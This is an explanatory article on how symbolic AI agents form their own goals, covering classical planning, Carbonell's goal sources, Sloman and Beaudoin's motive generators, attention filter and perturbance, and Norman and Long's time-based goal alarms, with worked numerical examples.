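# How Symbolic Agents Form Their Own Goals: Motivators, Drives and Rules

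## What it means for an agent to form its own goal

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A symbolic agent works with explicit data structures that represent facts it takes to be true, actions it can perform, and goals. A goal describes a state that the agent may act to bring about, such as "the battery is full" or "the kitchen floor is clean". Most planning programs receive their goals from a programmer or user. Since the early 1980s, a smaller line of research has tried to build agents that create some of their own goals. This step is usually called goal formulation, in which the agent produces a new candidate goal before deciding whether to pursue it.

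### What the classical planner leaves out

The usual point of comparison is classical planning, which took its familiar form in STRIPS, a planner Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. The planner receives a start state s₀ (a set of facts), a set of actions A, and a goal G (the facts that should hold at the end). Each action a has preconditions pre(a), facts add(a) that it makes true, and facts del(a) that it makes false. The planner can use a in a state s only if s contains all of pre(a), and the resulting state is (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a). A plan is a sequence of actions that starts from s₀ and ends in a state containing all of G, with each action usable in the state the previous one produces.

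Finding such a sequence can be very hard, because the number of possible sequences grows very quickly with their length. But G is an input, and nothing in the definition produces or changes it. The world also changes only when the agent acts. The planner stops once it has returned a plan or run out of options.

Carbonell (1982), in *Where Do Goals Come From*, examined the best-known planners and story-understanding programs of the time and found that all of them depended on goals supplied in advance. Such a program does nothing until somebody gives it a goal, works only on that goal, and then "resumes idling indefinitely", whether it succeeded or failed. In Carbonell's example, a planner stacking blocks cannot postpone the task when a threat or a greater need comes up.

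A year earlier, *A Model for Planning in Everyday Situations* (Wilensky, 1981) had given practical reasons why a planner working on its own needs more than this. The planner has to detect when it needs to act, for instance when its power supply runs low. It should be able to take opportunities unrelated to its current task. It also has to protect itself from dangers, including those its own plans create.

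In a thought experiment in *la VIDA*, Addison (2024) imagines Alfred, a household robot washed up on an unknown island without the family it serves. Alfred's battery is full and all its functions work, but there is no garbage to collect, laundry to do or floor to vacuum. A classical planner in Alfred's position has no goal G, and so no problem to solve.

Even if a designer gave the robot one general goal, such as "serve the family and stay in working order", the robot would still need a process that forms specific goals. "Stay in working order" is a condition to maintain indefinitely, whereas a classical planner needs a state to reach. Before the robot can plan how to deal with a leaking pipe, some process has to notice the leak and turn it into a specific goal. Deriving every goal from a single one is less plausible still for people. Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) argue in *A proposal for a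 study of motive processing* that people have several independent sources of motivation and no top-level goal from which the rest follow.

### Subgoals, and goals with no parent

Planners routinely create subgoals, which are goals that an agent forms only because they are steps towards another goal. For example, someone who wants dinner and finds the fridge empty forms the goal of getting to the shop. Carbonell describes a similar but longer chain of subgoals, in which satisfying hunger requires locating food, which requires knowing where food is, which may lead to searching or asking.

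Suppose that on the way to the shop, the same person sees a small child alone at the edge of a busy road. Getting the child to safety immediately becomes a goal, and no amount of planning for dinner would have produced it. A rough test for telling the two cases apart is whether the new goal would still make sense if the agent dropped the one it was already pursuing. Without dinner to make, the person would have no reason to go to the shop but would still have a reason to help the child.

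The test concerns the agent's *current* goals, which matters in cases like Wilensky's rolling boulder. His planner sees a boulder coming down a mountain, predicts that it will cross the planner's path, and forms the goal of preserving itself. A standing wish to survive does not count as this goal's parent because, in a design like Wilensky's, that wish is a stored condition that takes effect when matched. It is not among the goals the planner is making plans for, and no planning step leads from it to the new goal.

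Goals that come from outside the agent also have no parent goal. An agent's principal is the person or body it acts for, who may assign it goals. If the family tells Alfred to cook, cooking is not a subgoal of anything Alfred was doing, but Alfred did not form that goal. So a goal counts as the agent's own when the agent neither derived it from an existing goal nor received it from someone else.

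An agent forms its "own" goal in the modest sense that it chooses which goal to pursue on a particular occasion, without supervision. In Addison's implementation, the agent chooses from a library of possible goals, so the programmer still determines the range of goals it could pursue. Most of the values attached to those goals, such as difficulty and usefulness, are also hard-coded. Little in the classic systems resembles a machine inventing its purposes from nothing.

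### Carbonell's sources of goals

To explain where goals come from, Carbonell first listed their general sources in people: changes in the body, changes in mood or attitude, new knowledge, perceived changes in the world, social pressure, and service to other goals. The list covered nearly every goal one could attribute to a person, but he then dismissed it as "of very little use in developing a process model". It gave no detail about how any goal arises, and there was no reason to think that the goals under one heading shared a mechanism.

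His second attempt groups goals by the process that seems to generate them, at some cost in coverage.

| Source | What gives rise to the goal | Examples in Carbonell |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumentality | Planning for a goal the agent already has, or making such plans safer or cheaper | Locating food in order to eat; having a steady income |
| Internal drives | Bodily cycles, or an adverse change in the surroundings | Hunger and sleep; seeking warmth when the temperature drops |
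| Social goals | Life among other members of the species, with or without teaching | Becoming leader of the pack; obeying unwritten laws |
| Enjoyment | The prospect of pleasure | A hot tub; a stamp collection kept for its own sake |
| Mentally derived goals | Deliberate reasoning | Self-preservation, on inferring that a grizzly bear disturbed the camp; a choice of career |

The first row covers two kinds of goal. Direct instrumentality gives ordinary subgoals, while Carbonell's "derived" instrumentality gives goals that are less closely tied to any one parent. The distinction between subgoals and parentless goals is real, but derived instrumentality blurs it. For example, an agent with two conflicting goals acquires a third, to resolve the conflict. An agent with a rival may want to mislead the rival, even though its original plan didn't involve misleading anyone. A steady income serves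 so many purposes that it becomes a goal in itself, and it remains one if any single purpose is removed. Because such goals are useful for almost any end, an agent could also justify many actions by appealing to them.

The other rows show that a goal's content reveals little about its origin. Someone who climbs into a hot tub and someone who looks for shelter in freezing weather both want warmth, but Carbonell classes the first goal as enjoyment and the second as a drive because different circumstances trigger them. A camper who hears a noise and infers that a bear is nearby has the same goal as a camper who sees the bear, but the first reaches it through a chain of inference and the second through perception. These differences in origin are the useful part of the taxonomy for a designer, because each origin requires a different mechanism.

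Carbonell offered this only as an initial step, and it is still not a mechanism. Goals without a parent goal are easiest to find among physiological drives, and he suggested that a cognitive model might treat the process that generates them as a black box.

### From a source to an adopted goal

*A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems* (Hawes, 2011) offers a later division of the problem that is more specific about what has to be built. It sorts the literature by three questions: how a system encodes its drives, how it generates particular goals from them in the current situation, and how it selects the goals to act on. A household robot's battery can illustrate all three.

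The first step is to encode the agent's drives. A drive is a lasting need or interest, usually with a numeric strength, that can give rise to many goals. Several authors call it a motivation. The robot's need for power might be encoded as a number that rises as its charge falls. This number is not a goal, because it doesn't describe a state of affairs to bring about and it never goes away.

The next step is generation, in which a process compares the drive or the situation with a condition. The event or state that meets the condition is the trigger. If the charge drops below 20 per cent while the robot is upstairs, for example, the process creates the specific candidate goal "robot at the dock in the hall, battery full". The next day, the same drive will produce another candidate, perhaps with a different dock. Aaron Sloman, whose work began in the same period, calls such a process a motive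 generator.

The robot then has to select which goal to pursue. If it is carrying hot soup to someone when the candidate goal appears, it can turn round, finish the delivery first, or drop the candidate. Goal adoption is the agent's commitment to pursue a candidate goal, whether it made the goal itself or took it from another agent. A classical planner can start only after adoption, because it needs a goal G as input. Goal formulation supplies that input and leaves the planning problem unchanged.

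Keeping formulation separate from adoption matters because an agent that adopted every candidate goal would be redirected by each new event. Carbonell anticipated this problem, noting that a program can ignore the question of where to direct its attention as long as somebody else supplies all its goals, because the supplier has already excluded the distractions. A program that watches for its own goals must address that question continually.

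Some systems skip the first of Hawes's stages. An agent that deliberates about its goals is now called a "goal reasoning" system. Addison requires such a system, at minimum, to represent goals explicitly, formulate new ones in response to a trigger, and manage the results in some way. Addison doesn't require drives, so a simple rule that leads from smoke to the goal of finding its source would be enough. A drive adds a common origin for many goals and a number that the agent can use to compare them.

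### Where the idea came from

The oldest of these ideas come from psychology. In 1963 Ulric Neisser argued that human thinking, unlike any existing or planned program, grows out of a process of development, is bound up with emotion, and almost always serves several motives at once. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, took up the points about emotion and multiple motives. He conceded that most simulations of thinking seemed to have a single top-level goal, and set out to show how a mind that does only a few things at a time could still serve many needs.

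Simon argued that a goal usually combines several criteria. A man who dines on legally obtained roast beef while wearing a dinner jacket satisfies several at once, and any of them could be called the goal. Simon attributed much of the single-mindedness of programs to oversimplified criteria, not to a missing basic mechanism. He also proposed that a drive such as hunger evokes a goal such as finding food, which waits in a queue if the mind is busy. He specified that this works only if the needs together take up a small fraction of the available time and each goal arises early enough. Hunger, for example, must start well before starvation, with a margin that depends on how much food the body stores and how long a search usually takes.

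A queue cannot handle matters that need immediate attention, so Simon added an interrupt system. Some noticing must go on almost continuously alongside the main activity, and it must be able to interrupt that activity. He proposed that each drive rises with the hours of deprivation, faster for needs with a smaller store, and that its goal becomes urgent and interrupts once the drive reaches a threshold. Loud noises and anxious associations can also interrupt. Simon identified this interruption with much of what people call emotion. The paper is about human behaviour and describes no working agent of this kind, though it cites small precedents, such as a rote-learning program that broke off its work when a new syllable appeared.

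The next contribution came from programs for understanding stories. To understand a character's actions, a reader has to guess the character's goal, often before the text states it. In their 1977 book on scripts, plans and goals, Roger Schank and Robert Abelson proposed that goals arise from "themes". Someone in love, for example, will want to protect the loved one. *Understanding Stories in their Social Context* (Domeshek, 1988) recounts how they also sorted goals into types. Satisfaction goals, such as eating, recur on a schedule. Achievement goals, such as marrying someone, aim at a state that a person reaches once and then maintains. Preservation goals appear when something threatens a state the person values. Carbonell found themes unsatisfying because nothing explained how they operate or how anyone acquires them. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to his own drives, which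 are black boxes.

Wilensky extended themes from story understanding to planning. He held that a planner and a story-understander should share the same knowledge, so a theme that predicts a character's goal could also give a planner a goal of its own. To do this, he used a component called the Noticer, a collection of small procedures that only watch for conditions and report them. The designer registers a theme with the Noticer, for instance that when the internal value for hunger reaches a certain point, the planner should have the goal of changing that value. When the Noticer finds a match, it reports to a goal detector, which establishes the goal.

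The goal detector also had access to the imagined futures in which the planner tested its plans. A plan that would end in the planner's death could trigger a protective goal before the planner carried it out. Conflicts between goals needed no separate mechanism, because the detector treated a conflict as another pattern to recognize and formed the goal of resolving it. The same detector handled ordinary subgoals, so Wilensky's architecture had no separate mechanism for parentless goals either.

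His planner, PANDORA, was still under construction when he described it. Carbonell had planned but not built a background process that would watch the world and the agent's internal state and send interrupts to a "rational" processor, which could then create a goal, reorder the existing ones, or ignore the signal. At the end of the following year, Nilsson (1983), in *Artificial Intelligence Prepares for 2001*, argued that a project to develop a "computer individual" with a continuing existence would stimulate research in the field. Nilsson was one of the two designers of STRIPS, which stopped running once it had found a plan.

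## Motive generators and the attention filter in Sloman and Beaudoin's work

If any strong drive or loud noise can interrupt an agent's thinking, as in Simon's interrupt system, the agent needs a way to limit interruptions to a number it can handle. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who turned to AI, began working on this problem in the late 1970s. From 1991 he continued at the University of Birmingham with Luc Beaudoin, then a doctoral student, and others in the Cognition and Affect project. They proposed a filter that lets a new motive reach the agent's slower thinking only if a quick estimate of its importance and urgency is high enough.

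### Many motives and little time to think

Beaudoin and Sloman describe an agent whose motives come from independent sources, so their order of priority isn't fixed in advance. The agent can think about only a few motives at a time, and it can act on fewer still because it can't be in two places at once. Events also happen outside its control, sometimes too quickly for it to work out what they imply.

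Each difficulty would be manageable on its own. An agent with a single goal could give it full attention. An agent with unlimited capacity could think through every motive as it came up, and an agent in a slow world could put its motives in Simon's queue. An agent that faces all these difficulties at once has to decide which motives to think about without having time to think that decision through.

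Simon had already given a reason to doubt that several computers working in parallel would remove the limit on thinking. If two parallel processes use each other's results, each has to keep track of when the other last updated them. The more often the processes interact, the more closely something has to coordinate them, and Simon argued that the coordinator will work serially. For instance, two planners that share one helper could send it to two different emergencies unless something made them take turns.

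In Beaudoin and Sloman's design, simple monitoring processes run in parallel with everything else, like the noticing processes in Simon's interrupt system. But assessing motives and planning for them is slow, and the agent can do only a little of it at once.

### From generator to decision

Sloman uses the word "motivator" for anything in an agent that tends to produce, modify or select actions in light of its beliefs. One kind of motivator, the motive generator, produces motives, which are candidate goals together with whatever the agent has recorded about them. The process that gave the household robot its goal of recharging is a motive generator. Another kind, the motive comparator, is a standing rule for ranking motives.

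Beaudoin and Sloman's running example is a "nursemaid" program in charge of a nursery of robot babies. The nursemaid's concern for each baby generates motives, such as the motive to recharge a baby whose battery is low. The nursemaid also prefers older, faster and healthier babies, other things being equal. This preference never produces a goal by itself, but it can determine which of two babies the nursemaid helps first.

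After a generator produces a motive m, the agent gives it an insistence value I(m), a quick, rough estimate of its importance and urgency. The attention filter lets the motive through when I(m) > θ(t), where θ(t) is the threshold at time t. This takes one comparison per motive, however many other motives the agent has.

The filter's threshold rises when the agent's current task is important and urgent. Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska (2020), in *Mental Perturbance*, give the example of a hungry agent that detects a rare source of energy while under attack. One of its generators produces the motive to approach the source, but the attack has raised the threshold above that motive's insistence, so the opportunity might never reach the agent's planning processes.

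The agent has to compute insistence without deliberating. Suppose it is planning a rescue when a report of a low battery comes in. To judge carefully whether the report justifies an interruption, it would have to estimate how long the battery will last, how long the rescue will take and whether a helper will be free in time. The filter is supposed to hold back these calculations, and doing them would already interrupt the planning. So the agent has to estimate insistence with much less computation, such as by applying a fixed rule to the battery level.

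Once a motive passes the filter, the agent can give it slower thought. The agent may assess the motive's importance and urgency (both covered in full in a later section), what achieving it would likely take, and whether the present situation makes it unusually easy to achieve. The agent must also decide which motive to think about next, which Beaudoin and Sloman call deliberation scheduling. It can then retrieve a stored plan or construct a new one, and if time is short it can act on the first few steps of an unfinished plan.

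The agent may also reject the motive or postpone it. If it postpones the motive until conditions improve, it has to recognise when they have, so Beaudoin and Sloman suggest that it could set up a temporary generator to detect the improvement. The stages don't have to follow a fixed order. A very insistent motive can reach the planner without any assessment, and a rejected motive can appear again.

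Beaudoin and Sloman deny that an agent can always place its motives on a single scale. One goal may serve a person's health and another their friendships, and there may be no common unit for comparing the two. In the slow assessment, comparators can therefore leave some pairs of motives unranked. The quick estimate must still give every motive a number, its insistence, which the agent can compare with the filter's threshold. These numbers put the motives in order even when the agent's own values do not.

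### Two motives in a busy nursery

In Beaudoin and Sloman's scenario, the babies wander around a nursery divided into areas and bounded by ditches. They can fall into a ditch, run out of power, fall ill, or injure one another, because overcrowding makes some of them violent. The nursemaid sits outside the nursery and can't move. It depends on robot nannies, which have very little intelligence, to report problems and carry out instructions.

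A report is a signal with an intensity, a sender and a description of the problem. The sender computes the intensity by a simple rule, and insistence is based on this intensity. Nannies cannot detect a few problems, such as a baby that has wandered into an unwatched part of the nursery, so the nursemaid has to infer these and send the signal to itself.

| Problem | What determines the intensity | Ideal response |
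|---|---|---|
| Baby close to a ditch | Inversely proportional to the distance from the ditch | A nanny carries the baby to the centre of the area |
| Low battery | Rises as the charge falls | Take the robot to the recharge point |
| Injured baby | Number of injuries, and number of babies in the area | Take the baby to the infirmary and make sure a nanny is there |
| Overcrowded area | Number of babies in the area | Spread the babies more evenly |
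| Missing baby | Time since the last news of the baby, and the baby's age | Ask the nannies for information and search |
| Dead robot | Fixed and high | Remove it from the nursery |

Beaudoin and Sloman work through a short episode. At time 12 the nursemaid notices four babies in an area that can safely hold three, and sends itself a signal of intensity 3. At time 14 a nanny reports, with intensity 4, that a baby called Bi has a low battery. The nursemaid responds to the weaker signal first and has a nanny move one baby next door. The design allows this because insistence determines only whether a signal passes the attention filter, and scheduling determines the order of work.

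The nursemaid then starts to think about Bi. At time 16 it realises that an older baby, Bc, is not in its model of the nursery, and it sends itself a signal of intensity 5, which interrupts its thinking about Bi. Meanwhile a third baby, Ba, also has a low battery, but the nursemaid isn't attending to it.

The published episode includes no threshold and no intensity for Ba's signal, so the following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the threshold is 4.5 while the nursemaid is planning for Bi, and the intensity of a low-battery signal is 16 divided by the charge. This formula happens to fit Bi, whose signal had an intensity of 4 at a charge of 4. If Ba has a charge of 5, its signal has an intensity of 3.2.

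The motive to find Bc has an insistence of 5, so it passes the filter. The nursemaid suspends its plan for Bi and keeps a record of it. A full search would take a long time to plan, so the nursemaid asks every nanny to send a view of its area and sets itself a reminder to send out a nanny if Bc is still missing a little later. It can then return to its plan for Bi.

The motive to recharge Ba has an insistence of 3.2 and doesn't get through the attention filter. The nursemaid continues planning for Bi without assessing or rejecting it. That plan turns out to be more complicated than it looked, because the recharge point is in an area close to its limit. The nursemaid therefore has one nanny take Bi there and another move a different baby out.

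Ba can still get the nursemaid's attention in two ways. The nursemaid may finish with Bi, which lets the threshold fall below 3.2, or Ba's battery may keep running down. At a charge of 3, Ba's signal would have an intensity of about 5.3, enough to interrupt the planning for Bi. A motive that the filter blocks can therefore return if the problem lasts long enough for the generator to produce the motive again.

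### What the filter gets wrong

The filter can err by blocking a motive the agent badly needed to consider or by admitting one that wasn't worth the interruption. Raising the threshold makes the first error more common, and lowering it makes the second more common. Beaudoin and colleagues conclude that nobody can design perfect insistence and filtering mechanisms, because the rules have to be rough to be quick.

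The threshold should at least move with the situation, because some tasks can be interrupted with less harm than others. Let p be the probability that a motive with a given insistence is vital, M the harm from missing a vital motive, and C the harm from interrupting the current task. An interruption is worthwhile when pM > C, or p > C/M. Suppose, again for illustration, that M is 100. If the nursemaid is thinning out a crowded area and C is only 2, it should admit any motive with more than a 2 per cent chance of being vital. If it is directing a nanny to pull a baby back from a ditch and C is 40, the chance should be above 40 per cent. Doing this calculation for each motive would itself be deliberation, so the designer has to build the result into the nursemaid's rules beforehand.

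The rule for ditches shows how a vital motive can be blocked, because it sets the signal's intensity using only the baby's distance from the ditch. A slow baby 5 units from a ditch and moving towards it at 1 unit per time step will reach it in five steps, while a fast baby 20 units away and moving at 10 will reach it in two. Yet the rule makes the slow baby's signal four times as intense. The fast baby may produce no signal at all, because nannies report only babies within a set distance of a ditch.

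The designer could add the baby's speed to the rule, since nannies can inspect the babies they see. But the danger also depends on whether a fence is in the way and whether another nanny is close enough to help. Each addition corrects some mistakes but slows the rule, and a rule that took everything into account would amount to the deliberation it was meant to avoid.

Blocking a motive matters less if it can get through later. A battery runs down gradually, so Ba's signal grows stronger while there is still time to act. A baby running towards a ditch may trigger only one useful warning. The design lets a very intense signal interrupt planning quickly, but the threshold still depends on the current task, so the warning can fail to get through.

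Unnecessary interruptions are easier to correct, because the nursemaid can look at the motive and dismiss it. The signal for a dead robot always has a high intensity because a corpse makes the other babies more likely to fall ill, but removing it can usually wait until the nursemaid has finished saving a live baby. Nannies may also keep reporting a problem after the nursemaid has started to deal with it, so the nursemaid has to keep track of what it has already considered.

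These interruptions still create extra work for the nursemaid, which has to record where it was in the suspended plan and, when it returns, check whether the plan's assumptions still hold. If the interruptions come quickly enough, it could spend most of its time switching between plans without finishing any of them.

The filter in Beaudoin's design depends on how busy the agent is. Norman (1997), in *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy*, objected that it doesn't consider when a goal is relevant. An agent might turn to a goal well after its deadline, or plan for something that won't be worth doing until next week. Norman proposed instead that each goal have an alarm whose strength changes over time.

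### Motives that will not go away

The case of the missing baby can also go wrong if the motive keeps interrupting after the nursemaid has done what it can. Suppose the nursemaid has asked every nanny for a report and decided that it can do nothing more until the answers arrive. The generator for missing babies plays no part in that decision. It continues to measure the time since the last news of Bc, so the motive becomes more insistent, repeatedly passes the filter and keeps interrupting the plan for Bi.

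Beaudoin and colleagues call this kind of state perturbance. In a perturbant state, insistent motivators tend to disrupt or otherwise influence the agent's executive processes, such as planning, evaluating and scheduling. They would tend to do so even if the agent's reflective processes, which monitor and control its thinking, tried to prevent it. An interruption the agent could easily have suppressed is therefore not perturbance.

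The definition concerns a tendency, so an agent can be in a perturbant state while nothing is interrupting it. Beaudoin and Sloman use the example of a person in love. Thoughts of the loved one tend to interrupt whatever the person is doing, but a demanding task may keep them out for a while. The person is still in love during that time, and the thoughts are likely to return when the task becomes less demanding.

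Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, proposed that when something triggers a motive generator, the result can disturb processes that other motives have started. They called such disturbances emotions. Others objected that these states weren't emotions, and in 1992 the Birmingham group adopted the word "perturbance" for them.

Grief was the group's most developed example. Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin (1996), in *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes*, defined perturbance as a partial or total loss of control of attention and used it to interpret features of grief. They treat an attachment to another person as a structure spread throughout the mind, which includes expectations, habits, plans and its own motive generators. This suggests why bereaved people find it so hard to control their attention. The death doesn't remove the generators, so they may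 keep producing motives that concern the dead person, such as the wish to tell them some news.

Wright and colleagues presented this architecture as an early step towards one that could explain more, and did not claim that the human mind has it. Their analysis of grief therefore shows how a mind could lose control of its attention in this way, but we would need evidence about people to know whether this is what happens.

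### NML1 on paper and MINDER1 as a program

In 1991 Beaudoin was still programming the model of the nursemaid. His 1994 doctoral thesis, *Goal Processing in Autonomous Agents*, developed it into a much more detailed design for an agent called NML1. In Norman's description of the underlying architecture, a process that Beaudoin named "generactivation" checks the agent's beliefs against its desires and creates a goal, or activates the goal if it already exists. An activated goal that passes a "busyness filter" has "surfaced" and can direct the agent's planning and decision-making. Another level of processing controls how goals are managed, for instance by deciding which goal to think about next.

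Generactivation is meant to prevent duplicate goals. In the nursery example, if nannies send ten reports about the same low battery, the agent should end up with one goal activated ten times.

Norman, however, found a gap in how goals arise in Beaudoin's design. Some goals make sense only after the agent has thought about an event. For example, a warehouse robot that receives an order should decide whether to accept it before adopting the goal of filling it. A generator that fires on a simple condition can't make that decision. Norman suggested that the generator instead produce a preliminary goal, to consider the request. If that goal surfaces and the agent decides in favour, it can then generate the goal of filling the order. This solution works within Beaudoin's design, but it means that the agent's generators alone do not produce all of its parentless goals.

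The evidence from a running program comes from MINDER1, since NML1 was only a design. Wright and Sloman (1997) describe MINDER1 as an agent with limited resources in a changing simulated world, and report that perturbance can emerge from the interaction of its architecture's components.

Sloman (2004) points out in *What Are Emotion Theories About?* that a single example is enough to prove that something can occur, although it may be hard to check that the example is described correctly. By this standard, one running program is enough to show that an architecture without a component for emotion can lose control of its attention. It isn't enough to show that people lose control of theirs in the same way. Nor is it enough to show that an agent does better with a filter, which would require comparing it with the same agent without one.

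MINDER1 also left out much of the theory. Wright and Sloman present it as a partial realisation of the architecture and describe it only as "protoemotional". Perturbance in a simulation falls far short of grief, which the group says depends on attachments that reshape the whole mind.

The Birmingham group built a toolkit for exploring agents of this kind, and Sloman and Poli explain that they were mainly concerned with how agents performed in simulated time, not real time. In a simulation, the programmer can decide how much thinking an agent does between events, so any shortage of thinking time is the programmer's assumption. A robot in a real nursery would have only as much time to think as its hardware and surroundings allowed.

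### Whether emotion needs a component of its own

Sloman and his colleagues describe perturbance as emergent because it arises from the way the components interact and is not itself a component. Nothing in the design is labelled "emotion", and the features that together make perturbance possible each have a practical purpose unrelated to emotion. Generators run in parallel so that the agent can notice dangers while it is busy. Insistence is rough because it has to be computed quickly, and the filter exists because the agent can think about only a few things at once.

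Beaudoin and Sloman supported this view by criticising a rival theory. The psychologists Keith Oatley and Philip Johnson-Laird had proposed that when the prospects of a plan change sharply, special emotion signals lock the mind into one of a few modes, such as anxiety or anger. Beaudoin and Sloman replied that the prospects of people's plans change all day long and that few of these changes are emotional. People can even revise plans for very important goals coldly. A special system that responded to such changes would therefore produce emotions in many cases where people have none.

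Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002), in *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind*, disagreed. They worked at IBM on Joshua Blue, a project to simulate a mind that would acquire common sense from experience, with emotion built into its design. They granted that people's feelings may be their perception of the mind's control states, but argued that a complete mind needs a mechanism whose function is to produce such states.

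The mechanism Alvarado and colleagues proposed has two main parts, arousal and valence. Arousal determines how widely attention spreads, and strong arousal narrows it. Valence marks a situation as good or bad in relation to the agent's goals. Both signals can influence memory, perception and planning at once. Alvarado and colleagues argued that without such a mechanism, a designer would have to anticipate every conflict between processes and specify a response to each.

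They also cited evidence that brain injuries that impair emotion impair judgement too, and that changing people's emotions in experiments changes their memory, perception and attention. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio had made the argument from brain injury well known. Sloman replied that damage to one part of the brain may impair two abilities because both depend on a shared mechanism, even if neither depends on the other. This reply is weaker against the experiments, which manipulate emotion directly. But the experiments show only that emotion affects thinking, and because perturbance does so by definition, the experiments can't settle whether emotion is a separate component.

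Part of the disagreement is about what "emotion" means. Alvarado and colleagues use the word for a constant background of positive and negative evaluation that guides all thinking. Sloman objected that if "emotion" covers every goal and preference, the claim that intelligence requires emotion becomes trivially true. He used the word more narrowly for states in which one process disrupts or modulates another, and thought such states often interfere with sensible decisions. An agent could have goals, preferences and an attention filter and still rarely be emotional in this sense.

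According to Sloman, he and Croucher argued in their 1981 paper only that the mechanisms an intelligent robot needs in a fast-changing world will make emotional states *possible*. Many readers took them to mean that intelligence requires emotions. In a favourable commentary on the 1996 paper, the philosopher Margaret Boden read it as saying that emotions are essential to any complex intelligent system with conflicting motives. If emotions are by-products, that claim is too strong. The system needs the mechanisms, but a well-adjusted or lucky agent might rarely enter a perturbant state.

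The IBM objection has more force when it concerns learning. Alvarado and colleagues wanted a system that could learn which experiences matter, so that its designer didn't have to list every trigger in advance. In the nursery, the designer writes the rule for each signal, and the nursemaid can't discover that distance is a poor guide to danger when babies are fast. Beaudoin and Sloman recognised this limitation and left learned rules to a more sophisticated model. But the need for learning doesn't show that an emotion mechanism is needed, since an agent could also adjust its insistence rules by recording which interruptions proved worthwhile.

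### Later restatements

In *Perturbance*, Beaudoin, Hudlicka and Hyniewska (2017) complained that researchers had virtually ignored the concept since 2010. They also corrected the 1996 paper's definition, changing it from a loss of control of attention to a loss of control of executive functions, which also include planning and deciding.

In *Mental Perturbance*, Beaudoin and colleagues then extended the concept beyond grief, arguing that worry, obsession, infatuation and the repetitive thoughts found in insomnia and addiction could all be forms of perturbance. Psychologists already called many of these "repetitive thought", and some valued the term because it assumed no particular theory. Beaudoin and colleagues considered this a weakness, since a label that assumes no theory can't explain why the thoughts keep returning. Their own explanation is more informative but also more likely to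 be wrong, because it depends on the mind having something like generators, insistence and a filter.

Interest has since revived a little. Beaudoin reports in *More about the significance of mental perturbance* that the editors of a four-volume reference work on AI in cognitive science, dated 2026, selected the 1996 paper for it.

In the recent essay *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent*, Beaudoin separates several properties that people tend to lump together as the "strength" of a motive. Insistence is how persistently a motive competes for attention and other mental resources. Intensity, in this essay, is how strongly the motive disposes the agent to act, which differs from the intensity of a nanny's signal. Importance is the value the agent gives the motive through slower thinking. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may have a highly insistent thought of harming a relative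 and almost no disposition to act on it. Someone who needs to lose weight may judge the goal very important and still find that it seldom comes to mind or affects what they do.

The distinction matters for artificial agents because a single number can't represent all of these cases. Beaudoin imagines a household robot that is vacuuming when it detects that its owner has collapsed. It forms the goal of calling for medical help, which should be insistent enough to interrupt the cleaning. But the robot must also be able to stop acting on that goal, for example if the owner turns out to be exercising on the floor. If one number controlled both attention and action, a false alarm strong enough to make the robot look would also push it towards calling an ambulance.

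None of these restatements explains how an agent should arrive at its insistence values. In 1991 the designer wrote the rules by hand. In 2017, Beaudoin, Hudlicka and Hyniewska still listed how a mind manages insistence as a question for future research.

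## Goals that press harder as time passes

A warehouse manager who accepts an order on Monday for collection at ten on Friday has a new goal immediately, but can do nothing useful about it before Thursday evening. Simon's queue could still bring the goal up on Monday afternoon, and Beaudoin's filter could let it through on any quiet day that week. In the mid-1990s Timothy Norman and Derek Long, at University College London, proposed giving each goal an alarm whose intensity stays at zero until the goal is worth thinking about, then rises as the time to act approaches.

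Norman and Long (1994) distinguished goals that an agent creates in reaction to a situation from goals it creates in anticipation of one, and wrote that nobody had considered anticipatory goals in much depth. Norman and Long (1995) then presented alarms as the implemented part of a larger design for agents that generate and manage their own top-level goals. *Alarms* gives a formula and an example from a simulated warehouse. Norman revised the scheme in his 1997 thesis.

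The alarm hides a goal from the planner until the goal becomes relevant. Without the alarm, as Norman points out, the planner would have to reason about every goal from the moment it exists, and working out the best combination to pursue would soon become too hard as the number of goals grew.

### Goals made by decision and goals that recur

The warehouse agent gets its goals in two ways, one of which is by deciding to adopt them. When a customer's order comes in, a small monitoring process, similar to those in Wilensky's Noticer, reports it, and the agent decides whether to accept. In Norman's version, the agent accepts if the order is profitable and the customer isn't known to be unreliable. It then creates the goal of having the order ready, with an alarm attached. It deletes this goal once it has filled the order, can no longer fill it, or no longer wants to.

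An agent doesn't have to decide to create a replenished goal. For example, an automatic process can create the goal of restocking a commodity every Thursday, so the agent normally needn't think about it for the rest of the week. When the agent deletes one of these goals, the process creates the next one with a new deadline and alarm.

Norman distinguishes replenishment at fixed intervals from replenishment by timetable. Suppose a customer collects the same order every Friday at ten, and one week the agent finishes it half an hour late. If the next deadline is set a week after the last success, it moves to half past ten and the agent will be late again, whereas a timetable keeps the deadline at ten.

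Replenishment saves reasoning, but some goals must also recur because no event would prompt them. The warehouse agent can read its order book only in the office. If an order arrives while the agent is tidying a storeroom, it cannot notice, so it needs a recurring goal to go and check the book.

A fixed interval can also become wrong, for instance when a heat wave empties the ice cream shelf before the next order is due. The agent can still decide to reorder when it sees that stock is low. Norman suggested that the agent should shorten the interval if it keeps having to do this, and lengthen it if stock keeps passing its sell-by date. His program could add and remove recurring goals but couldn't adjust their intervals.

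### The alarm function

To set an alarm, the agent needs five numbers: the deadline D, the time L it expects acting to take, a delay time s before which acting is pointless, an initial intensity a, and a maximum intensity b, which reflects the goal's importance. An order of frozen food, for example, has a delay time because the food would thaw if the agent brought it out too early.

The alarm should reach its maximum at the last moment when the agent can start and still finish on time, which is P = D − L. The intensity A(t) is then:

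- 0, when t is before s;
- a + (b − a)(t − s)/(P − s), when t is between s and P;
- b, when t is after P.

An illustrative goal has a deadline of 60 and needs 20 units of time for action. Its alarm has a delay time of 10, an initial intensity of 0.2 and a maximum of 1.4. The alarm peaks at time 60 − 20 = 40. Between times 10 and 40 it rises by 1.2, or 0.04 per unit of time, so at time 25 its intensity is 0.2 + 15 × 0.04 = 0.8. If the agent's threshold is 1.0, the alarm triggers at time 30, 10 units before the last safe moment to start.

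Triggering only makes the agent consider the goal. The agent still has to decide whether to activate it, which in this scheme means passing it to the planner.

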